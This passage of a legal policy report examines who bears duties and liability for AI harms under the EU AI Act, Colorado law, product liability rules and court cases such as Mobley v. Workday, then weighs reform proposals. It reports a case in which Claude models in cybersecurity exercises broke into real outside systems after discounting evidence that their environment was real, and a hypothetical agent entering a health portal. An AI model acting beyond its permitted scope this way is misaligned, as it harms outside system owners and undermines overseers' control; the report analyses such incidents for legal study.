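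Neither role would have brought many duties. Most of a deployer's obligations concern high-risk systems, and entering a health portal by mistake does not make an agent high-risk. A breach in Australia would also probably fall outside the Act's rules for systems, unless the agent was in use in the EU as well or people there used its output.

The duties on general-purpose models have a better chance of applying, because OpenAI sells its models in the EU. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires a company to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A breach with minor effects might not count as serious. Even if it did, the report would go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Neither Article 55 nor the Code expressly requires the company to warn the owner of the system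 that its agent entered, although the owner needs the warning most. This part of EU law doesn't clearly give that duty to anyone else either.

US state laws would add little. Colorado's AI law assigns no role to anyone here, because the agent made no consequential decision. California's SB 53 mostly defines critical safety incidents in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects would probably not qualify.

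The second event occurred during cybersecurity exercises. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

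If Anthropic ran an exercise itself, it would probably be the deployer, because it was using its own system. If it hired a testing company, that company might be the deployer, because it was operating the model under its own authority, even though evaluators normally have no role under the Act. However, the Act may not apply to these activities at all, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

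The exemption raises two questions about the exercises:

1. Was the model already on the market? If so, the exemption would not apply to a test of that model. A test of an unreleased version could still qualify.
2. Did the configuration error turn the exercise into real-world testing? Under Article 3(57), such testing takes place outside a laboratory or simulated environment, tries out the system for its intended purpose, and aims to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. The models did reach real systems, but nobody planned a real-world test, and breaking into strangers' computers was not their intended purpose.

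Under a literal reading of the definition, a test would remain exempt even if the system accidentally escaped the simulation. But closed tests are exempt because they are unlikely to harm outsiders, so a court could decide that a test loses its exemption once it reaches the real world, whatever the testers believed.

But losing the exemption might change little. The safeguards in Article 60 cover only real-world tests of high-risk systems, and Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or other systems. An authority could therefore decide that the Act applied to Anthropic's exercises and still find no specific rule on how to run them safely.

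The same uncertainty affects more ordinary tests. Schnurr describes companies that put unreleased models on public websites where people compare their answers, or give selected customers a private preview. Treating all these tests as real-world testing or market release would burden a practice that helps companies find faults, but if they were all exempt, a company could expose thousands of people to a model before any of the Act's duties applied.

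Recital 97 can exempt a company's purely internal use of its own general-purpose model from the duties on model providers, but only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. As Schnurr notes, the exception does not cover models with systemic risk, so a lab can't avoid its duties on such a model by keeping it for internal work. If an internal agent opened strangers' health records, that use would also not qualify, because it would affect people's rights.

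The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, described earlier, suggest that it considers at least some of these incidents within its remit. The duties on providers of models with systemic risk are probably its strongest basis for acting. Criminal law is a weaker basis, because offences of unauthorised access generally require intent, and a tester who believes a network is simulated does not intend to enter a real one. If no one has committed a crime, protection depends on whether someone had a duty to check the connection before the test began.

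## Who pays after harm: liability between developers and deployers

When no AI law required anyone to prevent a harm, the injured person may still be able to sue under older law, such as negligence, product liability or discrimination law. These laws could make the gaps described so far less important if companies took care to avoid paying damages. But they have their own roles, such as "employer", "agent" and "manufacturer", and a company that fits none of them may owe nothing.

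### How Colorado divides fault

Colorado's 2026 law gives individuals no new right to sue. A rejected applicant in Denver can't take the employer to court for failing to explain the rejection, because only the attorney general can enforce that duty. The applicant can still sue for discrimination under existing state law. For those suits, the Colorado General Assembly added rules on dividing liability between developers and deployers:

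- The court allocates fault between them according to their relative fault.
- The law creates no joint and several liability, which would let the applicant collect the whole sum from either company, except where existing law already permits it.
- A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The tool must also have materially influenced the decision.

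In a hypothetical case, a court finds that the hiring tool discriminated against older applicants and awards one of them $100,000. It assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor, which never tested whether the tool's rankings differed by age, and 40% to the employer, whose recruiters noticed the pattern and kept using the tool.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Employer pays | Applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
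| Both companies can pay | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| The vendor is bankrupt | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| The vendor is bankrupt, but existing law makes the two jointly liable | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The employer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended | $0 | At least $40,000 | Uncertain |

In the last row, the statute does not specify whether the employer must pay the vendor's 60% or that share goes unpaid. A court would probably initially assign the employer a larger share for choosing that use.

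The vendor keeps this protection even if it never gave the employer the required documentation. The employer's liability is then unclear, because a separate subsection preserves a deployer's liability for unintended uses "if the developer of the covered ADMT complied" with the documentation duty. An employer could therefore argue that the vendor's failure to provide documentation frees the employer from liability too. That argument should fail, because under the same law using automated technology is no defence to a discrimination claim.

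Without further rules, a large vendor could use its contract to make the employer reimburse the vendor's $60,000. Colorado voids such a clause if it covers a company's liability for its own acts or omissions that breach state anti-discrimination law. A vendor that supplied its documentation can still enforce the clause when the employer used the tool in an unintended way. The vendor would owe no damages under these rules in that case, so the exception probably matters most for legal costs. Both companies may also buy insurance.

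Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* calls the protection for unintended uses a significant change from the 2024 act. The law firm also quotes the court order in xAI's lawsuit, which covers replacement legislation as well as the original act, so the suspension of enforcement still applies after the repeal. The attorney general may not start enforcement over violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. The order binds only the attorney general and does not stop an applicant from suing for discrimination.

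The vendor may not be liable at all. Colorado's employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and anyone who aids them. The new rules provide that a developer "may be held liable", but they create no right of action, so a vendor could argue that they only divide liability that another law establishes. The applicant would then have to show that the vendor fits a category in an older law, such as employment agency.

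### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and the case has been in a federal court in California for almost four years. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because the complaint did not support treating Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent.

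Mobley's second attempt partly succeeded. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) explains that Judge Rita Lin again refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview. One rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In Lin's view, supplying a spreadsheet or email program would not make a company an agent, because employers do not delegate that job to such software.

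Lin was openly trying to avoid a responsibility gap. She imagined a vendor that secretly programs its software to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who didn't know this would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* reports a related concern that companies could otherwise "escape liability" by handing hiring decisions to somebody else or to AI.

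In June 2026 Lin went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday's liability as an agent under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable. The claim survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so a vendor based elsewhere might escape the state's law.

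Whether a company is an employer's agent depends on the work the employer delegates to it, whereas a developer's liability in Colorado depends heavily on how it marketed or documented the tool. A vendor could therefore be an agent even if its terms disclaim any role in hiring. The lab that developed the vendor's model fits the category less well, because no employer delegated anything to it.

Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. In May 2025 Lin let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether federal age law allows applicants to bring this type of claim. A higher court could still reject the claim after years of work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*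 (2026), Workday asked Lin on 10 November to break up the age group and to refuse further groups based on race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### Chatbots as defective products

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let the mother argue that Google was a component manufacturer, because Google had allegedly helped build its models into the app.

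That ruling covered companies at two levels of the AI supply chain without relying on an AI statute. But the companies agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court considered whether a chatbot is a product. Other judges are therefore free to disagree with the ruling.

*Emma Doe v. Google*, a lawsuit over a 13-year-old girl's use of Gemini, illustrates how claimants can struggle to get evidence. The complaint relies on a school's logs of the girl's searches, which contain Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. It accuses Google of withholding the rest of the conversation. A US claimant can normally demand such records once the parties begin exchanging evidence, but must first write a complaint strong enough for the case to reach that stage.

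### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU legislation will settle whether software is a product, a question the Florida judge had to work out. EU consumers have been able to claim for defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, but it was disputed whether the old directive covered software sold on its own. The revised directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly includes software and AI systems. It covers products that come onto the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

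An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the defendant refuses, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

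The directive's main role is the manufacturer. A recital states that the provider of an AI system under the AI Act should be treated as a manufacturer, but the directive's roles and the Act's differ further along the supply chain. The table uses the health app as its example.

| Company | Under the AI Act | Under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | Provider of the system | Manufacturer |
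| Lab | Provider of a general-purpose model | Manufacturer of a component, liable if a defect in the model made the app defective |
| Company that alters the app and supplies it | Provider, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system | Manufacturer, if it substantially modifies any product outside the first maker's control |
| Importer | Checks the provider's paperwork | Liable alongside a foreign manufacturer |
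| Distributor | Checks markings and documents | Liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request |
| Clinic | Deployer | No role if it only uses the app; national law on negligence and medical care applies |

If both the app maker and the lab are liable, the patient can recover the full sum from either. The two companies can argue afterwards about who should bear it, so a dispute over their roles no longer delays the patient's compensation. The lab has a defence if the app's design or the app maker's instructions caused the defect. A company that integrates a small supplier's software can agree not to claim the money back from that supplier, but no contract can limit what the companies owe the patient. In Colorado, the victim instead bears the risk that one company can't pay, unless existing law provides otherwise.

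The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as it still controls the software. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that faulty updates and missing security updates can both make the manufacturer liable. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act for small software makers. This is plausible because most apps are not high-risk under the Act, but any app could injure someone.

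### Open-source software and bad advice

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into a product, liability falls on the business rather than the volunteer who wrote the software. This rule protects the hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model, but it may not protect the two-person company in the fuse-box example, which had no duty under the AI Act to test its model. If the company published the model as part of its business, the neighbour whose flat burned could try to claim compensation from the company, and perhaps from the lab.

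The company could reply that its model only supplied information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product because a column in it gave wrong health advice, and a recital in the new directive states that information is not a product. But an AI system generates its advice rather than printing what an author wrote, and the directive would protect few people from chatbots if it did not cover their output. The neighbour's claim is uncertain until a court decides.

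### How far member states have got

A directive needs national legislation, and Austria will miss the deadline of 9 December 2026. Its draft law was open for comment until 12 November, and Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. In general, a claimant cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian injured by an app in January 2027 may have to use the old law, interpreted as closely to the new rules as its wording allows, or sue the state for missing the deadline.

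### What the directive leaves out, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The rejected applicant in Dublin could not claim under the directive because discrimination does not count as damage, and a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into could not claim because it is not an individual.

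The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these claims. It proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The proposal concerned claims based on fault under national law, and would have made two main changes:

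1. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. A defendant that refused would have had to disprove the breach that the evidence was meant to show.
2. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty, and the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, courts could have presumed that the breach caused that output.

The proposal covered deployers as well as manufacturers, and any harm that national law compensates. It might have helped the Dublin applicant obtain the vendor's test results. But the applicant would still have had to prove fault, and for high-risk systems the second change relied mostly on duties in the AI Act. Where that Act gave a company no duty, the applicant would often have had no breach to rely on. The proposal would have made existing duties easier to enforce but left many of the gaps between them.

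Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen considers the AI Act sufficient to address the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may be sufficient to prevent harm, but its fines do not compensate victims.

### Whether courts can fill the gaps case by case

There is a good case for leaving gaps to the courts. A judge can look at what each company did, while a legislature has to guess in advance which companies will matter. Without needing a new definition, Lin found that laws written decades before AI screening could cover a vendor, and the Florida judge found that existing law could cover the supplier of a component. Courts can also address harms from uses that are not on any high-risk list.

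This works best when a single product seriously injures an identifiable person. It is much harder when software slightly reduces many people's chances, as Mobley's case shows.

Proof is the first obstacle. Mobley's legal theory doesn't require him to prove intent, but he must show that a specific practice put older applicants at a significant disadvantage. Workday says that the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages, and that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation. It also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected everywhere. Still, the applicants have to show that the software made a difference. A duty to test the software's rankings by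 age before sale would have produced the missing evidence, which is one reason liability can't simply replace duties.

The case is also slow. Mobley sued in February 2023, and the hearing in March 2027 will decide only who may sue together. Employers may have replaced the software several times before anyone rules on whether it was fair.

Individual losses can be too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a biased ranking cuts an older applicant's chance of a $60,000 job from 5% to 4%. The applicant's expected loss is $600, or one percent of a year's pay, which is far less than an expert would charge to analyse the software. Across a million such applications, the same bias would cost older applicants $600 million.

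Group lawsuits exist for this situation, but they have limits. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites court filings that put the number of applications rejected through Workday's software at about 1.1 billion. In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the possible size of the age group, which Workday had put in the "hundreds of millions", was not a reason to withhold notice. Even if the figure were only 100 million, the 15,000 who joined would be about one in 6,700. Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, and that a court would have to examine its role job by job because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject.

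A public agency could bring such a case without waiting for thousands of people to come forward. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, supported Mobley in 2024. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the legal theory Mobley's case depends on, that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects alone. Private claimants can still use that theory, but they now have to find the evidence and money themselves.

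## Proposals for closing the gaps

Lawsuits such as Mobley's take years and reach only some of the people affected, so most proposals for closing responsibility gaps concern duties that apply before any harm occurs. The mildest proposals would only match the role names that existing laws and standards use. Others would move duties to different companies, require companies to share more information, or replace several laws with one.

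### Crosswalks between standards

A crosswalk is a table that matches parts of one document with parts of another. NIST has prepared several for its AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists others that users of the framework submitted. A listed crosswalk must reflect the framework accurately, but NIST does not endorse the other document or vouch that either one fully covers the other.

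Crosswalks, which are tables matching the terms of one standard or law to those of another, save work for a company that follows one standard and wants to adopt another. They could also settle disputes that come only from terminology, such as whether a clinic or its supplier "deploys" a health app. For example, a row could show both sides that the AI Act's "deployer" corresponds roughly to the ISO "customer".

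Some matches are closer than others, however. In NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, the framework's section on accountability closely matches clauses called "Allocating responsibilities" and "Approval process" in a draft standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. In another crosswalk, NIST more loosely pairs advice on defining who reviews risk management with clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, whose titles don't mention who does the work. A third, on the NIST site, associates the task of mapping risks with the people who make an AI application, measuring risks with those who use it, and managing risks with those it affects. These links shouldn't be read as a division of labour, because a clinic that only uses the health app should do all three, and its patients cannot manage the app's risks.

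A crosswalk also can't create a missing duty. In Colorado, a component maker doesn't have to provide documentation if it has no actual knowledge of how a customer uses its component. A table comparing Colorado law with the AI Act would show that only the AI Act requires documentation in this case. A legislator might notice the omission and correct it, but until then the landlord still could not demand the documents.

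### Machine-readable vocabularies

Golpayegani and colleagues built two ontologies for the AI Act. An ontology is a formal, machine-readable vocabulary of terms and the relations between them. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 basic concepts, and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) has 402, most of them more specific. AIRO takes its definitions of provider and deployer from the AI Act and its definition of developer from ISO/IEC 22989.

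The researchers tried the vocabularies on Proctify, a fictional tool that watches students' faces during online exams. Its record lists one company as both provider and developer, a university as deployer, instructors as users and students as subjects. They also wrote rules that let a computer identify systems likely to be high-risk. A similar rule could flag any record that lists no provider. If another company took over the health app and left that field empty, an auditor might then notice that nobody was collecting error reports anymore.

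A complete record does not prove that anyone is doing the work it describes. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be assaulted again. Officers can raise the score, but according to an outside audit cited by Golpayegani and colleagues, in most cases they trusted it despite warning signs. A record could truthfully list the officers' power to raise the score as a safeguard, even though they usually did not use it.

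Other researchers, including a group at IBM, have used these vocabularies. Of 121 works citing the two original papers, 22 reused AIRO and eight reused VAIR. These counts don't measure whether responsibilities became clearer. The vocabularies focus on AI systems and leave out the AI Act's separate duties on general-purpose models, so they are less useful in disputes between a lab and the companies that build on its model.

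### Duties for whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

A law could list the tasks that prevent harm and assign each to the party that can do it at the least cost, instead of giving most duties to one role. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law in 1970, and lawyers call that party the "cheapest cost avoider".

The table applies the idea to the hiring tool. All the figures are invented. They assume that 200 vendors build on the lab's model and that 400 employers use this vendor's tool.

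| Task | Lab | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether the underlying model describes older people less favourably | €30,000, once for all vendors | €30,000 each, or €6 million for all 200 | Not practical |
| Test whether the finished tool ranks older applicants lower | Cannot, because it lacks the vendor's scoring instructions | €50,000, once for all employers | €20,000 each, or €8 million for all 400 |
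| Check whether recruiters challenge doubtful rankings | Cannot see them | Cannot see them | €2,000 each |

A different party is best placed to do each of the three tasks. A rule making the vendor responsible for all of them would be simple, but the vendor could not do the last one.

This approach could close gaps where no one is responsible for a duty and gaps where the responsible party lacks control or information. Reed and colleagues use the same logic when they pair knowledge with control. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also calls for responsibility to follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". The AI Act already does this in places, for example when it divides the duties to label synthetic content.

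The main objection to least-cost prevention is that legislators seldom know the costs, which also change with the technology. If a statute put the duty on whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply, the lab, the vendor and the employer would each produce figures to argue that someone else could do it for less. The principle is therefore more useful as a guide for drafting laws than as statutory wording. The cheapest preventer may also have little reason to act. In the example, the lab would pay €30,000 for a test that mostly benefits its customers and their applicants, so it probably needs either a legal duty to run the test or a price that covers it.

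### Whom 272 experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the best available survey of who should act. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

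The experts rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. The experts were also asked how vulnerable each actor was to the same risks.

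| Actor | Responsibility (median) | Vulnerability (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 for nearly all risks | Typically 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 for most risks | Not summarised |
| Affected people | 2–3 for most risks | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Infrastructure providers | Described inconsistently | 2 for most risks |

Experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI had high responsibility for most risks, particularly failures of system safety and malicious use. One reason is that a safeguard in one model can reduce many risks at once, whereas a company further down the supply chain may act too late or on too small a scale. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

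Experts agreed less about actors in the middle of the scale. The paper describes the responsibility of infrastructure providers as comparatively low in one passage, but elsewhere describes the ratings for these companies, deployers and users as moderate to high for many risks. The comments on discrimination, the risk closest to the hiring tool, also conflict. One expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than its makers. Another thought cloud companies highly responsible because many developers switch on the platform's bias detection and trust it.

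The study therefore supports giving developers of powerful models strong duties on weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. It offers much weaker support for requiring those developers to test a hiring tool. It also can't show who could prevent a harm at the lowest cost, because the researchers did not ask what any measure would cost or whether it would work. A rating of 5 could mean that an actor can prevent the harm, ought to prevent it or helps to cause it. The infrastructure provider category combines cloud companies with data suppliers, though the two know quite different things.

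The panel was not a representative sample. Some experts nominated themselves, and 79% of those who gave a location were from Europe or North America. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results. A more representative panel would not fully settle who should be responsible, because disagreement about responsibility is largely about values.

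### Roles for hosts and integrators

A legislature can close some gaps by giving a role to companies that have none. Virginia's vetoed "integrator" and Colorado's proposed "midstream developer" would do this for companies that build other companies' AI into their own products. Hosts are the more obvious omission from the AI Act. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that large cloud companies now run platforms where customers can choose among many companies' models. Microsoft's platform offered more than 1,700 models and Google's more than 130.

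Such a platform fits none of the Act's roles well. Distributors mainly handle systems, while these platforms mostly offer models. Classifying the platform as a model provider would give it duties it could not perform, such as documenting training it did not carry out.

Meyers and colleagues suggest that platforms are better suited to passing on news of serious incidents, vulnerabilities and updates, because they already deal with both developers and customers. In the fuse-box example, the hosting site could have warned registered users who had downloaded the faulty model, without having to test millions of models itself.

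As with integrators, a new role would create a boundary to dispute, here between commercial platforms and simple repositories such as Hugging Face. Meyers and colleagues think the law should not regulate the two in the same way. A heavy duty might also lead hosts to remove little-known models rather than examine them. Requiring hosts only to forward warnings would largely avoid that problem. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the paper's supporters, both run commercial platforms, and a light duty would suit them. California's duty on hosting platforms, which begins in January 2027, should provide some evidence of what hosts can manage.

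### Joint responsibility

When two companies each say that a duty belongs to the other, the law could give it to both. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does this for organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data. These "joint controllers" must agree on who does what and make the essence of the agreement available to the people whose data they use. Whatever they agree, a person can exercise their rights against either one. Each can also be held liable for all the damage and then recover the other's share.

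Under a similar rule for AI, the lab and the vendor would have to agree on who tests a fine-tuned model, and a regulator could demand the results from either. Meyers and colleagues propose something similar, which they call "accountability across the value chain". Authorities and end users could expect an answer from any company in the supply chain without first working out how the companies had divided the work.

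Joint responsibility works well when parties dispute who holds a duty, but poorly when the party that holds it lacks the control to fulfill it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German education company was a joint controller with Facebook because it ran a page there. The company received only anonymous statistics about visitors and could not change how Facebook collected their data. The court added that joint responsibility need not be equal, which leaves room to give more of the work to the stronger party. But a small vendor sharing duties with a large lab could easily end up, like that company, responsible for practices it cannot change.

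Sharing a duty can also make each party careless. The Delphi study warns of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many actors ends up with none of them. To avoid this, the agreement would have to make one company responsible for each task, and the other would remain answerable if that company failed to do it.

### Keeping a duty until someone takes it over

Duties can disappear when a role changes hands. Under the AI Act, for example, a recruitment agency that rebrands a vendor's tool takes over the provider's duties at once, even if it doesn't know about them. A residual duty would address this by requiring the vendor to keep specified tasks, such as receiving error reports and storing documentation, until the agency confirmed that it had taken over and could do the work.

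Under EU waste law, a business that hands its waste to another company for preliminary treatment generally remains responsible for the waste's complete recovery or disposal. This gives the business a reason to choose a competent contractor. Neither the AI Act nor Colorado's law has a general rule of this kind.

A business usually knows when its waste has left the site, but a software vendor may not know that anyone has changed its product. The agency might also refuse to confirm the handover, leaving the vendor responsible indefinitely. For open-weight models, a broad residual duty would give the releaser continuing obligations involving thousands of strangers.

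These objections justify a narrow rule. The rule could cover only tasks that the first holder can still perform, and could end a fixed time after the first holder gives the successor the necessary documents. The vendor would then have reason to require customers to report their modifications. The rule would not help if the first holder had gone bankrupt, so someone else would still need copies of the documentation.

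### Value-chain neutrality and incident reporting

Meyers and colleagues doubt that a fixed list of roles can cover the many ways companies divide up work. They propose "value-chain neutrality", under which the law would not favour one arrangement of the supply chain over another without a good reason, such as clear accountability. They accept that one company should have the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, because otherwise several might repeat the same compliance work. For the period after the sale, they would rely more on a general principle that every company must help ensure that it and the others have the information they need to meet their obligations and resolve incidents.

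The proposal mainly addresses responsibility holders that lack information. Meyers and colleagues identify one clear omission in the AI Act. If a model poses no systemic risk, the Act does not require its provider and the companies that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents. Schnurr notes that under EU market surveillance law, the provider of any AI system covered by the Act must inform authorities if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk. But a warning to an authority may not reach the model's provider or that provider's other customers.

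To spread such warnings, Meyers and colleagues want the industry to set up a shared database of AI incidents. One precedent they cite is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system in cybersecurity, which gives each known flaw its own identifier so that companies can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Another is the US Federal Aviation Administration's central hub for aviation safety information. If a vendor found that its tool marked people down for career breaks, a standard report could alert every other vendor using the same model. Companies would need time to fix dangerous flaws before publication, and guidance on sharing information without breaking competition law.

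A duty this broad may be too vague to enforce. The vendor could claim that the lab should have known what information the vendor needed, and the lab could reply that the vendor never asked for it. The same paper acknowledges that the AI Act's provisions on monitoring after sale do not specify what happens when a company withholds information. It recommends clearer enforcement and a way to settle disputes.

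Aviation offers only limited evidence that the proposed AI incident database would work, because aviation has far fewer operators and they are much more used to reporting incidents. Existing AI incident databases rely largely on reports from users and lack a common format. Companies have little reason to report their own failures voluntarily, so reporting would probably have to be compulsory for at least the most serious incidents.

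### Model contracts and official guidelines

Two remedies need no new legislation. Article 25(4) of the AI Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms for providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Schnurr suggests that these terms specify how each kind of information should travel, according to its sensitivity. For the hiring tool, the contract with the lab might include these clauses, with invented deadlines:

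- The lab publishes the model's purpose, main functions and current version.
- Within ten working days of a request, it gives the vendor its test results by age group, in confidence.
- It describes unrepaired security flaws to an independent tester, who tells the vendor only whether the safeguards are adequate.
- Within 48 hours, and without waiting to be asked, it warns the vendor of any serious incident that the model caused in another customer's product.
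- If it cannot supply something, it explains why, and an agreed expert decides what it must provide instead.

The documentation template in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could be a starting point. It applies to every kind of model, so the parties would need to add information specific to hiring.

Good contract terms would help a vendor that lacks information and might prevent disputes about who does what. A clause requiring notice of changes could also keep duties from being lost in a handover. But a large lab can refuse the terms, and Schnurr concedes that voluntary cooperation may break down when an incident occurs. The EU's standard clauses for transferring personal data abroad are harder to refuse than voluntary AI terms, because companies need a lawful basis for many transfers and may not weaken the clauses.

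Official guidelines can resolve disputes over the Act's wording. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the AI Office was preparing them and asked for examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. Schnurr would accept numerical thresholds in some areas, even imprecise ones, because a rough rule may be better than uncertainty. Guidelines are probably the quickest way to settle a dispute over who holds a duty, but they don't bind the courts and cannot impose a duty that the Act leaves out.

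### One definition everywhere

A more ambitious proposal is to replace conflicting laws with a single definition of each role. In the United States, Congress could do this by enacting the national framework that the president's 2025 executive order called for. The EU and other jurisdictions could align their definitions by agreement.

A national definition could save small companies a lot of money. Suppose a vendor sells its tool in 12 states that each have their own AI law, and working out its role in each takes 40 hours of legal advice at $500 an hour. The total of $240,000 would be a serious expense for a company with ten employees, though trivial for a large competitor. A national definition would remove most of that cost. It would also keep companies from mistakenly applying one state's definition of a role to another state's duty.

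However, a uniform law would not remove gaps caused by a law's own wording. If Congress adopted Colorado's definitions, component makers that avoided learning what their customers were doing would escape the documentation duty in all fifty states. If other countries copied the AI Act, they would also copy the exception that can leave a company without help after it changes a system's purpose.

There is some evidence of this danger. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD's influence on official definitions helped countries harmonise their rules but also spread ambiguities from one document to the next, though their findings concern models and systems rather than roles. Despite the shared wording, people have many different systems in mind when they use the term "AI", as NIST (2026) observes in slides on its standards work.

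Separate laws also let legislatures learn from one another, as when New York moved its frontier law closer to California's. A uniform definition is safer once several jurisdictions have tried it and corrected its faults, but few of these duties have been in force long enough for anyone to know which definitions work.

Until then, governments could accept paperwork prepared for another jurisdiction's rules. Colorado could accept the instructions that a vendor wrote for the AI Act, with a short supplement for anything missing. California's SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. This would avoid much of the duplicated work without requiring every jurisdiction to adopt the same list of roles.

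### Which proposal fits which gap

The ratings below are rough judgements and assume that each proposal is well drafted and that companies comply with it.

| Proposal | No holder | Disputed holder | Holder without control or information | Duty lost in a handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalks and ontologies | No | Partly, if the dispute is about terms | No | Partly, if a record shows that a name is missing |
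| Duties based on least-cost prevention | Yes | Only if the law names the holder | Yes | No |
| Roles for hosts and integrators | Yes, for those companies | No, and they add a boundary | Partly, because hosts can forward warnings | No |
| Joint responsibility | No | Yes | No, and it may add such holders | Partly |
| Residual duties | No | Partly | No | Yes, while the first holder still exists |
| General duty to cooperate and an incident database | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
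| Model contract terms | No | Partly | Partly, if the supplier agrees | Partly, if they require notice of changes |
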